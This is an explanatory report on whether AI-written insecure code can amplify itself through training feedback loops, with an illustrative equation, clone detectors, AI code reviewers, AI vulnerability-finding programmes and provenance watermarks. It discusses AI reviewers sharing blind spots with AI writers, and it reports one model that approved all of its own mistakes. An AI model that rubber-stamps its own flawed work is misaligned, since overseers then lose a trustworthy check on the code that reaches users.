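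Evertz and colleagues then used the first fine-tuned model to measure the perplexity of each generation's code. Average perplexity rose, as did the variation between samples, which means that later models wrote code that was increasingly improbable under the first model. This is evidence of drift, but unusual code isn't necessarily broken or insecure. They warn that such models could introduce subtle vulnerabilities, but they report no security test of the code. The starting data, which the paper calls real, also seem to have been written by a model. The dataset's name, "self-oss-instruct-sc2-exec-filter-50k", indicates that an earlier model, StarCoder2, wrote the samples and that its developers kept those that ran.

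No published experiment seems to have tracked how the frequency of particular CWEs changes from one generation of models to the next. Model collapse could plausibly make code less or more secure, depending on whether secure or insecure patterns were rare to begin with.

Suppose only 2% of the Node.js file servers in a training set check that the requested file is inside the public folder. That check could easily disappear after a few rounds of training, and every later model would then write the insecure version. But if 98% include the check, the flaw is more likely to disappear because it is rarer.

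Developers often set a model's "temperature" below 1, which can speed this up by making likely choices even more likely. When there are only two options, a temperature of 0.8 raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Suppose a model starts with the average rates from Veracode's October tests, writing an SQL injection flaw in 16% of the relevant answers and a cross-site scripting flaw in 82%. Suppose also that a single choice decides whether each answer is secure, and that each new model learns perfectly from the previous model's output and nothing else. After five rounds at this temperature, the SQL injection rate would be about 0.6% and the cross-site scripting rate about 99%.

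A collapsing model could also appear to become more secure only because less of its code works, so researchers would have to report the share of working programs that are insecure.

Future commercial models will probably not collapse the way these small ones did. They train on code from people and many different models, and AI-signed work still makes up well under half of public commits and pull requests in the available counts. A company would also notice if a new model's programming scores fell by two-thirds, and would be unlikely to release it. The loss of a single safeguard would be much harder to notice, because ordinary programming tests don't include attacks.

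## A model of when insecure patterns grow or fade

Nobody has measured the whole loop, but a small equation can show what would have to be true for an insecure pattern to become more common. The equation below combines the four links for a single pattern, such as pasting a visitor's text into a database command. It is an original illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented unless they come from a named source.

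### One round of the loop

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of the relevant training examples that use the insecure pattern | 10% at the start |
| *w* | Share of each training corpus that is new since the last one | 30% |
| *a* | AI-written share of the new code | 50% |
| *h* | Insecure share of the new code that people write | 10% |
| *k* | Transmission factor, the model's emission rate divided by *p* | 1.5 |
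| *σ* | Survival ratio | 1 |
| *r* | Share of old insecure examples that developers repair between one corpus and the next | 0 |

The relevant examples are those that do the task in question, which here is searching a database. A model trained on them writes the pattern in a share *m* of its answers, where

*m* = min(1, *kp*).

The minimum is there because no model can write the pattern in more than 100% of its answers. Review then changes the mix. If insecure answers are *σ* times as likely as secure ones to be published and stay published, the insecure share of the surviving AI-written code is

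*q* = *σm* / (*σm* + 1 − *m*).

The pattern's share of the next corpus is

next *p* = (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)*p* + *w*[*aq* + (1 − *a*)*h*].

The first part is the old code, minus repairs. The second is the new code from AI and from people.

In the main example, the first model writes the pattern in 15% of its answers, and people write it in 10% of their code. Half of the new code comes from each, so the pattern makes up 12.5% of it. New code is 30% of the next corpus, so the pattern's share of the corpus rises from 10% to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 12.5% = 10.75%. The next model learns from that corpus and writes the pattern in about 16% of its answers.

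### Where the share settles

Suppose review makes no difference (*σ* = 1) and nobody repairs old code (*r* = 0). Then *q* = *kp*, and the share stops changing when the next *p* equals the current one.

1. Setting them equal gives *p* = (1 − *w*)*p* + *w*[*akp* + (1 − *a*)*h*].
2. Subtracting (1 − *w*)*p* from both sides and dividing by *w* gives *p* = *akp* + (1 − *a*)*h*.
3. Solving for *p* gives the stable level, *p* = (1 − *a*)*h* / (1 − *ak*).

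The formula works as long as *ak* is below 1 and the resulting *kp* is no more than 100%. The new share of each corpus, *w*, affects how quickly the pattern reaches the stable level but not the level itself, so it doesn't appear in the formula. If people write the pattern 10% of the time, the stable levels are as follows.

| AI share of new code | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
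| 30% | 8.2% | 10% | 10.4% | 12.7% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 10% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 10% | 91% | 91% |

A model that copies its training data faithfully (*k* = 1) keeps the pattern at the human level, no matter how much of the new code it writes. The pattern rises above that level only if the model writes it more often than it appears in the training data, or if review favours it. A higher AI share magnifies the bias in either direction. With *k* at 0.5, for example, moving from 50% to 90% AI-written code makes the pattern much rarer.

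In the two 91% entries, the model reaches the limit and writes the insecure pattern every time. The only secure examples left come from people, who write a tenth of new code and avoid the pattern in 90% of it.

The levels differ so much because of the loop gain, *a* × *σ* × *k*. In the main example, the gain is 0.75 and people's insecure code makes up 5% of all new code. Models trained on that code add another 3.75 percentage points, models trained on that addition add 2.8, and so on, until the total approaches 20%. The additions shrink in this way whenever the gain is below 1. If it is above 1, the pattern would keep spreading through AI-written code even if people stopped writing it.

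A rare pattern therefore rises above the human level when *σk* is more than 1, and it can sustain itself even if people stop writing it when *aσk* is more than 1. The first threshold is easier to cross. If AI writes half of the new code and review is neutral, *k* has to exceed 1 for the first threshold and 2 for the second.

The closest published analysis is *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022). In its set-up, people and the latest model both add labelled examples to a growing dataset, and each new model trains on all of it. Taori and Hashimoto prove that if each model's output differs from its training data by at most *δ*, the output drifts from the human level by at most *δ*/(1 − *a*) in total.

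The main example reaches this limit exactly. At the stable level, the pattern makes up 20% of the corpus and 30% of the model's answers, so *δ* is 10 percentage points. Dividing by 0.5 gives a drift of 20 points, from the human level of 10% to 30%. But Taori and Hashimoto assume that *δ* doesn't grow as data accumulate, whereas keeping *k* constant makes *δ* double from its initial 5 points. If *δ* stayed at 5 points, the pattern would settle at 15% of the corpus instead of 20%.

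### How review changes the result

Suppose reviewers in the main example catch enough flaws to make insecure AI-written code half as likely to survive as secure code (*σ* = 0.5). The stable level falls from 20% to 8.3%, which is below the human level even though the model still amplifies the pattern. If instead the model copies faithfully but insecure code is 1.5 times as likely to survive as secure code, perhaps because it is shorter and easier to approve, the pattern settles at 16.3%.

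If reviewers approve everything, the survival ratio is 1. Their carelessness doesn't make the pattern more common by itself, but it also doesn't correct any amplification by the model.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar kind of selection in image generators. Midjourney, for example, offers a user four pictures, and the one the user picks may end up in a public dataset. The paper proves that if each model trains only on the selected output of the previous one, the output eventually consists only of what users like most. When users choose from a very large number of options, each option's new share follows the formula for *q* above, with *σ* as the ratio between the weights of the insecure and secure versions.

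Even a small preference for a pattern is enough to keep it spreading if no human-written code enters the loop. With faithful copying and a survival ratio of 1.2, a pattern that starts at 10% would pass 50% after 13 rounds. If people write half of the new code, the pattern settles at 12.1%. This agrees with another result from Ferbach and colleagues, that including real data in every round limits the drift. They tested the theory on images and artificial data, not on code.

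The survival ratio may also change between rounds. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* warns that an AI reviewer may come to approve everything if it changes along with the code model. That would move *σ* towards 1. Human reviewers can change too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which people's preferences shift as they see more of a model's output. Developers who see the same insecure query every day might stop noticing it.

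The effect of review is even harder to predict when several models are in the loop. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* describes research showing that when models train on each other's output, human selection can have a stronger effect, a weaker effect or the opposite effect to the one people intended. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), which studies loops of this kind, cites evidence that retraining combined with feedback from use can amplify a bias in preferences. The equation can't represent these interactions because it has only one model and one survival ratio.

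### How quickly the share changes, and the effect of repair

With neutral review and no repairs, the gap between the pattern's current share and its stable level is multiplied each generation by

1 − *w*(1 − *ak*).

In the main example this factor is 0.925, so the gap halves in about nine training generations. The pattern would take that long to go from 10% to 15%, or about nine years if a company built a new corpus every year.

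The most alarming stable level in the table, 91%, is also the slowest to reach. It assumes 90% AI-written code and *k* at 1.1, and with 30% new code in each corpus, the pattern would take about 770 generations to get there. After ten generations, it would have risen only from 10% to 12.7%. Models and programming habits would change long before the pattern reached 91%, so the stable level is a poor forecast. It is more useful to know whether the pattern is currently growing, and how fast.

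Repairing old code lowers the stable level, which becomes

*p* = *w*(1 − *a*)*h* / [1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*) − *wak*].

If developers repair 5% of the old insecure examples each generation, the stable level in the main example falls from 20% to 13.6%. This small rate has a large effect because old code makes up 70% of every corpus, and an unrepaired example can influence many models. A repair lowers the level only if it reaches the copy the AI company collects.

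### The comparison with epidemics

Epidemiologists use the basic reproduction number, R₀, for a similar purpose. It is the average number of new cases that one case causes when everyone is susceptible. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) explain in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that an outbreak is generally expected to continue if R₀ is above 1 and to end if it is below 1.

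*Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) applies the idea to malicious programs that copy themselves between computers. Its reproduction number is *β*/*μ*, the rate of infection divided by the rate of recovery. The equation for insecure patterns has a similar ratio when the pattern is rare. An insecure example leads to new ones at a rate of *waσk* per generation, and this is divided by 1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*), the rate at which repairs and dilution by new code remove old ones. Without repairs, the ratio is the loop gain, which is 0.75 in the main example. Repairing 5% per generation lowers the ratio to 0.67.

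With a reproduction number of 0.75, the insecure pattern still doubles from 10% to 20%, because people keep writing it themselves. A disease with the same number would die out unless travellers kept bringing it into the country. So a reproduction number below 1 doesn't mean the loop is harmless.

The comparison works better for copied code. *Beyond Dependencies* borrows three ideas from research on social contagion: exposure, infectiousness and susceptibility. A developer has to come across code before copying it, some code is more attractive to copy, and developers on some projects copy more readily than those on others. The flawed Node.js file server spread in much this way.

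Setó-Rey, Santos-Martín and López-Nozal say in *Vulnerability of Package Dependency Networks* that packages fit the comparison with infectious disease less well. A flaw passes only from a package to the software that depends on it, and repairing the original package is enough to stop further spread, whereas curing the first patient doesn't cure the people that patient infected. The researchers still use immunisation, meaning extra protection for selected packages. In simplified networks based on PyPI, Maven and npm, most of the risk came from one large group of packages that all depended on each other, directly or indirectly. Protecting that whole group would remove almost all of the risk, and protecting a much smaller set would work nearly as well.

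An AI model is a common source that spreads a flaw to all its users at once, rather than from person to person. A single release can also change its transmission factor, *k*. Suppose the pattern in the main example has reached 20% of the corpus, and the company then corrects the next model so that *k* falls from 1.5 to 0.2. The emission rate drops immediately from 30% to 4%. The pattern's share of the corpus falls more slowly, to 16.1% in the next generation and eventually to a new stable level of 5.6%.

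A new release can also write vulnerable code more often than the model before it. Yan and colleagues found this for GPT-4o compared with GPT-3.5-turbo, and for Llama 3 models compared with the earlier CodeLlama models. They tested only eight models, and the training data and methods had changed too, so they don't conclude that newer models are less secure because they are newer. These were changes in emission rates, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of each change was due to *k* and how much to the training data.

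A single figure for each release would still hide differences between models and between insecure patterns. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons of model generations for testing only one model tier per family and averaging over all types of weakness. Companies also sell smaller, cheaper models, and the weaknesses in AI-written code differ between programming languages. The transmission factor could therefore rise for one pattern in Java while it falls for another in Python.

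### Which values researchers have measured

Even in medicine, reproduction numbers are uncertain. Delamater and colleagues note that the number for measles is often given as 12 to 18, based partly on data more than a century old, while a 2017 review found plausible values from 3.7 to 203.3. They call many of the inputs to such calculations "merely educated guesses". Models of software risk have the same problem. In *Research on network security vulnerability risk contagion in software supply chain*, Cai, Xiong and Lian (2025) simulated how risk spreads among attackers, software suppliers and users, with some values taken from expert opinion and case reports. They concluded that targeted attacks spread risk faster than random ones. This is plausible, but the simulation can't confirm it independently of those chosen values.

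There is more evidence about the AI-written share of new code than about the other quantities in the feedback loop. Estimates for public code range from about 5% to 40%, depending on the date and what researchers count, but the share in a leading company's training corpus is unknown. The proportion of new code in each corpus, *w*, is a guess, because companies rarely say how much old material they keep.

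The one rough measurement of the survival ratio is about 1.05 at the merging stage, based on Rabbi and colleagues' figures for AI-written pull requests.

The estimated repair rate, *r*, depends heavily on the kind of code. Reid, Rahkema and Walden found that developers rarely repaired copied flawed files, so *r* may be close to zero for clones. For npm packages, Robinson and colleagues found a median of 4 years and 11 months between the first vulnerable release and the fix. If developers repaired flaws at a steady rate, *r* would be about 13% a year. This value is optimistic for public code in general, because it covers only flaws that somebody found and fixed.

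With one new corpus a year, a repair rate of 13% would lower the stable level in the main example from 20% to about 9%. Depending on the repair rate, the same AI bias could therefore double the pattern's share or leave it slightly below the rate at which people write it.

The human rate, *h*, is largely a guess for any particular pattern. SQL injection was among the five most common security problems in the Python functions that Improta and colleagues scanned, but most functions don't query a database. To estimate *h* for SQL injection, researchers would have to count only database queries, both secure and insecure.

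The best evidence on the transmission factor comes from the same experiment. Quality problems of all kinds affected 4.98% of the functions in the training data and 5.85% of those the model wrote, which gives a *k* of about 1.17. For security problems alone, *k* was slightly below 1. Both figures come from fine-tuning, not pretraining.

### What happens if *k* isn't constant

The equation assumes that doubling a pattern's share of the training data doubles how often the model writes it. Improta and colleagues' second model is evidence against this. They removed every function with a detected quality problem from its fine-tuning data, but 2.16% of the functions it wrote still had one. With a constant *k*, the equation would predict none. Some of the problems probably came from pretraining, and others may be mistakes that models make regardless of their training data. One of the most common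 problems, leaving the parentheses off a function call, is rare in human-written code.

A straight line through the two results gives an emission rate of 2.16% + 0.74*p*. Suppose AI writes half of the new code, and nobody repairs or filters it. If people write a flaw 1% of the time, its stable level is 2.5% using the line and 1.2% using a constant *k* of 1.17. If people write it 10% of the time, the stable level is 9.7% using the line and 12.1% using the constant *k*. So for the more common flaw, the loop lowers the rate slightly in the first version and raises it in the second. Two data points are too few to show which version is right, and in a real loop the pretraining data would change as well.

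The transmission factor can also depend on whether a pattern is in the majority. In one of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, a model labelled the people in photographs of activities such as cooking. For the activities they examined, about 70% of the training labels were female, but the first model chose a female label 90% of the time. The transmission factor was therefore 1.29 for the majority label and 0.33 for all the others combined. After 16 rounds in which the model supplied half of the new labels, it chose a female label 95% of the time. In activities where most labels were male, the bias towards male labels grew.

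How a model chooses its output also affects how much a pattern grows. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-2 on a dataset in which it had written 80% of the new sentence endings. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds when the model sampled from its likely words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it used beam search. Training was otherwise the same.

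Code models also seem to favour established tools. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that they consistently chose well-known libraries over newer ones that were quickly gaining popularity. They also preferred Python for tasks where it wasn't the best choice. The paper didn't test security or compare the choices with the models' training data, but the results suggest that *k* may be higher for patterns that are already common.

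If this preference were extreme, the result would depend on how common the insecure version was at the start. Suppose a model always writes whichever version of a database query is most common in its training data. AI writes half of the new code, and people now use the insecure version only 10% of the time. If the insecure version starts below 50% of the corpus, the model never writes it and its share moves towards 5%. If it starts above 50%, because most older code used it, the model always writes it and its share settles at 55%. In the second case, the insecure version stays in the majority even though people now rarely write it.

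Post-training could stop the outcome from depending on that history. If the company trained every new model until it wrote the insecure query in only 5% of its answers, whatever the corpus contained, the pattern would settle at 7.5% from either starting point.

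## Finding and removing insecure patterns

Review and repair depend on finding the insecure pattern. Researchers have spent years building tools to find copied flaws, but a model can write the same flaw in a form that these tools don't detect.

### Searching for copies of a known flaw

The simplest tools use fingerprints. VUDDY replaces the names of variables, data types and called functions with standard symbols, then hashes each function and looks for the result in a list of hashes of known flawed functions. It can therefore find a copy with new names, but it misses one with an added line, because the line changes the hash. ReDeBug searches for the lines that a security fix removed and the lines around them, so it misses copies in which those lines look different.

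*VulCoCo* (Bui, Tun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from `file`, a program that identifies file types. One of its functions enlarged a block of memory without checking whether the requested size was too large for the computer to represent. The radare2 project had a copy of this function with different names and layout and a few extra lines. Older clone detectors missed the copy, which still had the flaw.

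Slicing follows only the variables involved in the flaw and ignores most of the function. *A Slicing-Based Approach for Detecting and Patching Vulnerable Code Clones* (Alomari, Vendome and Gyawali, 2025) describes srcVul, a tool that compares the flawed and repaired versions of a program to find the changed lines. For each variable in those lines, srcVul collects a slice, which is every line that defines or uses the variable, even if those lines are far apart.

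The paper's main example is a flaw in the Linux kernel's sound code, which changed a shared list without first locking it, so two simultaneous changes could corrupt the computer's memory. The slice for one variable, `parent`, has four lines in a 24-line function. srcVul reduces it to four numbers: how many slices it combines, how many lines it has, how many other names it involves, and how far apart its first and last lines are, each divided by the function's length. These are (0.042, 0.167, 0.042, 0.833), compared with (0.045, 0.182, 0.045, 0.818) for the same function in an older kernel. The two sets of numbers score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions, and srcVul reports a clone at 0.8 or higher.

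Alomari and colleagues tested srcVul on four large projects with 1,438 known vulnerabilities and report that it found 75% of them and that 91% of its warnings were correct. When Bui and colleagues ran it on other projects, it returned millions of matches. They read a random sample of 100 and found no vulnerable clones.

Bui and colleagues' result is more believable, even though they were promoting a rival tool. The four numbers measure the shape of a slice, not what the code does. A rough calculation gives the repaired sound function a score of about 0.99 against the flawed one, so srcVul would report the repaired one too. The original test also counted matches with srcVul's own database as correct, and only some of them were checked by hand.

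VulCoCo, the rival tool, adds a language model. It first converts each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for code with similar meaning. It then finds functions close to any of 9,539 known flawed ones and discards those closer to the repaired version. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4 compares each possible clone with the flawed original and its repair to check whether the flaw is still there.

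To test the tool, the researchers made 1,000 clones of all four types, from exact copies to complete rewrites, using 100 flawed functions and their 100 repaired versions. When VulCoCo listed the five most likely clones of each flaw, 68% were correct, compared with 32% for the best older tool. But Claude Sonnet 4 had also written 800 of the clones, which may have made them easier for it to judge. Without a language model, VulCoCo still scored 63%, so most of its accuracy came from the embeddings.

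On ten real projects, VulCoCo found 127 vulnerable clones and raised 98 false alarms. FIRE, an older and more conservative tool, found 17 clones with no false alarms. VulCoCo's reported detection rate of 100% means only that it found every clone that any of the tested tools found, and the number they all missed is unknown.

In a wider search, Bui and colleagues sent 400 pull requests to 284 projects. Maintainers merged 75 (19%), closed 89 and did not respond to the rest. Most of the closed requests were for real clones in functions the project never used. The merge rate is close to the share of notified projects that repaired the copied file server (14%).

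### When a model writes the flaw from scratch

A clone detector needs a known flawed function to compare with. Suppose one developer's item search contains these lines:

```python
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

Another developer asks a model for a product search and gets this:

```python
def find_products(conn, request):
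    term = request.form.get("search")
    sql = f"SELECT id, price FROM products WHERE title = '{term}'"
    return conn.cursor().execute(sql).fetchall()
```

Both programs paste the visitor's text into the database command, so both allow SQL injection. But they share no lines, and replacing the names with standard symbols would not make them match. An embedding might place them close together, but it might also place a secure product search close to both.

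Data-flow analysis follows a visitor's text from where it enters the program, through each variable, and gives a warning if it reaches a database command. In the first program, the text goes from `name` to `query` to `execute`, and in the second, from `term` to `sql` to `execute`. One rule can catch both, and it gives no warning for a parameterised query, because the text never becomes part of the command.

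The analyser can still miss the flaw if a project uses its own database function that the rule doesn't list, or if the text passes through code it can't trace. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that analysers don't detect flaws that depend on what a program is meant to do. If a shop shows one customer another customer's orders, an analyser may not flag the code if its rules don't specify who is allowed to see them.

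### How many flaws the checks catch

There is better evidence on how often static analysers raise false alarms than on how often they miss flaws. Kordonsky and colleagues judged most of the findings they checked to be genuine, but Akhoundali and colleagues successfully attacked only 39% of the flagged file servers that they could run automatically. Miss rates are harder to measure because researchers need a complete list of the flaws in the code.

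Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested AI reviewers on security flaws in code from their own company, Airbnb. Outside researchers, hired testers or Airbnb's engineers had reported each flaw, and Airbnb had since fixed it. In one test, the AI reviewed the pull request that introduced the flaw. In the other, it searched the repository as it was just before the fix. The AI was not told what the flaw was in either test.

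| AI reviewer | Known flaws found in 40 pull requests | Known flaws found in 49 repository versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

The samples are small. After allowing for the number of comparisons, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests is statistically significant. Opus 4.7 scored low partly because it didn't open any files for 12 of the 40 pull requests. Many of these changes were tiny, such as a new setting.

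The models missed different flaws. Three times, GPT-5.5 read files that loaded data unsafely and reported nothing, while Sonnet 4.6 reliably caught this flaw. In another case, Sonnet 4.6 described a missing permission check as unconventional coding, while GPT-5.5 identified that it let anyone act on behalf of any user.

The pull request test was probably harder than everyday review, because every flaw in it had already got past Airbnb's own checks. The repository test may have been easier than a real search, because the researchers kept only flaws that a model could confirm when told what to look for, and gave the reviewer a list of files to start from. GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer, including its own, matched the known flaw.

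Current models are probably better at finding vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not count false alarms, because a finding that matched no known flaw could still be real. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tend to report flaws in correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. When a reviewer gives many false alarms, developers waste time checking them and may start to ignore its warnings.

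### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

An AI reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the flaws that the AI writer tends to produce. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* expresses this in a formula for the share of all answers that contain a flaw the reviewer misses:

escape rate = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance.

The covariance is positive when the model writing the code makes most of its mistakes on the tasks where the reviewer misses most flaws. Suppose the model writes a flaw in 10% of its answers and the reviewer misses 30% of flaws on average. If the two rates are unrelated, 3% of answers contain a flaw that the reviewer misses.

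Now suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, the model writes a flaw 2% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of flaws. On hard tasks, the rates are 18% and 50%. The averages are still 10% and 30%, but flaws escape on 0.2% of easy tasks and 9% of hard ones, so the overall escape rate is 4.6%. If the reviewer approves all secure code, the survival ratio is 0.46 instead of 0.30.

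Any two reviewers can miss the same flaw, because some tasks are hard for everyone. Similar models may do so more often because they share training. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 working versions of a missile-defence program in three languages, then tested each version on the same million inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions, so training may not be the main cause. A similar experiment with human programmers in 1986 also found shared failures.

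Using different versions of a program still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from three versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. They tested the programs for correct answers, not for security.

Models can recognise many of their own security flaws. In *Broken by Default*, models reviewed 89 programs that they had written and that a mathematical checker had proved vulnerable, and they identified 70 as vulnerable. But the experiment doesn't show whether they were worse at finding flaws in their own code than in other code, so it can't reveal a shared blind spot.

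In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old Python code and then checked whether its behaviour had changed. They caught about 68% of the changes overall, but one model approved all of its own mistakes. That model sometimes correctly explained how division had changed between versions of Python, then concluded that its code was unaffected.

Having a second model review AI-written work can catch more errors, but it isn't clear that the gain comes from using a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. One review by the original model plus one by a different model caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model in the test, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain might come from using a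 better reviewer.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should replace human reviewers, but it acknowledges the risk of shared blind spots and recommends using several different models. Different models may still miss some of the same flaws. Static analysers don't learn from public code, so they can serve as an external check for the flaws their rules cover.

Giving a model the analysers' results also helps with repair. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 security-sensitive tasks and then repair them. Feedback from an AI reviewer reduced the analysers' findings by 42% on average, and adding those findings to the feedback raised the reduction to 57%. The second figure probably overstates the improvement, because the same analysers were used to guide the repairs and to measure the result. Between 15% and 22%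 of the repairs also introduced a new type of finding.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI systems can now find and repair flaws in large projects without help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws and patched 11 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average.

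The results from 2026 are much larger in scale. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic's wider effort, Project Glasswing, uses its models to search important open-source software for vulnerabilities. Outside security firms help check the findings before they go to maintainers.

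On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. An earlier version of the same page, quoted by Coopersmith (2026), listed 1,596 disclosed and 97 patched as of 22 May. The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of the vulnerabilities without a known patch had been reported so recently that maintainers had barely had time to fix them, and some may have a patch that Anthropic doesn't know about.

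VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. VulnCheck, a security company that has criticised the project, took both numbers from Anthropic's public ledger. Most of the findings appear to be what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, meaning all the possible flaws the model suggested, counted before anyone checked them. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so the 629 patches for 5,087 disclosed flaws are a fairer measure of repair. Neither count shows how often maintainers accept AI-written patches, because they may have written the fixes themselves.

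VulnCheck's count shows a backlog in human review. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates, and people had reviewed only about 6,000. About 1,650 findings in the ledger were duplicates, and VulnCheck argues that duplicates increase when findings wait so long that someone else reports them first.

Anthropic now offers to send unchecked reports to projects that volunteer, through a service called OSS Scanner, which would move this work to maintainers. When VulnCheck wrote, curl's developers had assessed 25 of its published reports and accepted only six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. VulnCheck therefore doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. That figure seems to cover only findings that outside firms had reviewed, so both results may be right. The curl result still suggests that maintainers may receive many reports that aren't vulnerabilities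 when nobody checks them first.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that reports already overwhelm many projects. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a different approach, in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This shifts much of the sorting from maintainers to someone else.

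Merging a patch doesn't always protect users either. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers added to a project's main code but not to the released versions people were using. A fix in the main code may be enough to interrupt the feedback loop, since AI companies usually collect that version.

### Whether AI repairs more flaws than it adds

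There isn't enough evidence to tell. Anthropic knew of 629 patched flaws by November, and the Vibe Security Radar's founder estimated that there were roughly 400 to 700 AI-introduced vulnerabilities by March. These totals aren't directly comparable, because many of the patched flaws were probably human mistakes from before coding agents existed, and the estimate of AI-introduced flaws excludes those nobody has found.

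Singla and colleagues found that agents added slightly more vulnerable package versions than they removed. But the study did not cover flaws in the code that agents wrote themselves.

The total number of published vulnerabilities doesn't show whether developers are adding more flaws. Epoch AI examined a rise in CVEs reported by 21 major organisations and concluded that easier discovery almost certainly explains part of it. Better AI tools for finding flaws would increase the count even if developers were adding fewer than before.

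A convincing study would take a random sample of public projects, including small and new ones, and scan them at the start and end of a year with the same version of the same tools. Researchers would confirm some of the findings with working attacks. They would then trace each new flaw to the change that introduced it and each flaw that had disappeared to the change that removed it, and record whether AI had written those changes. This would show whether AI-written changes had removed more flaws than they had added.

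The sample should include small projects because the large repair programmes mostly leave them out. OSS Scanner favours established software that many people depend on, and new projects don't typically qualify, but they may contain much of the recent AI-written code. Fixing a serious flaw in Firefox protects many people but changes only a few of the examples in a training corpus.

### What provenance labels can and can't do

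Provenance records, which show where code came from, could help researchers trace flaws and help AI companies choose training data, but each type is easy to lose.

| Record | What it shows | What it survives | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit label | That an AI tool took part in a change | Copying the whole repository with its history | Combining commits, turning the label off, or copying only the files |
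| Signed build record | Which source code and build system produced a package | Downloading and passing on the package with its record | Copying code out of the package |
| Code watermark | That a particular model probably wrote a piece of code | Copying the code without its history | Renaming, editing or having another model rewrite the code |

A signed build record can reveal that someone has replaced a package with a malicious one, because the signature won't match. But it doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the source code. It also doesn't show whether the code is secure, so a package with an SQL injection flaw can have a valid record.

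A watermark is a statistical pattern in the code itself. As the model writes, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one. Anyone with the key can later count how many words came from the favoured half.

Watermarking works best for long pieces of text with many possible wordings. In code, often only one word or symbol is correct. Suppose a file has 100 places where the model had a real choice, and it picked from the favoured half in 70 of them. Unmarked code would average 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so 70 is four standard deviations above chance. In a short database query with 16 such places, the same 70% would be about 11 instead of 8, only 1.6 standard deviations above chance. If someone then renamed the variables, even that weak signal might disappear. A watermark may therefore identify a long AI-written file but miss a short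 insecure snippet that people copy from it.

Labels also have no effect on training unless the people who build the corpus keep the commit messages that contain them and act on the labels. Removing all labelled code would discard secure examples along with insecure ones, and would miss AI-written code from tools that don't label their work. Filtering code by security avoids both problems.

Labels would be more useful for measurement. They would let a company estimate the AI-written share of its corpus and test the feedback loop by training one model with the labelled code and one without it.

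### Where to intervene

| Point of intervention | Who can act | Link it weakens | How quickly it works | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model output** | AI companies, and developers through instructions and checks in coding tools | Emission | Immediately for a new check, or with the next model release | Code already published, and other companies' models |
| **Review before merging** | Maintainers and code-hosting sites | Survival | From the next pull request | Projects without review, and flaws the reviewer can't recognise |
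| **Published code** | Maintainers, with help from researchers and AI repair systems | Survival, and therefore re-entry | Days to years, depending on the project | Abandoned projects and unrecorded copies |
| **Tutorials and documentation** | Authors and the sites that host them | Learning, since models train on these pages, and the human mistakes that models inherit | Immediately for new readers, but years for the code they publish | Copies people have already made |
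| **Corpus filters** | AI companies and other corpus builders | Re-entry | With the next model trained on the filtered corpus | The public code itself, and flaws the filter misses |
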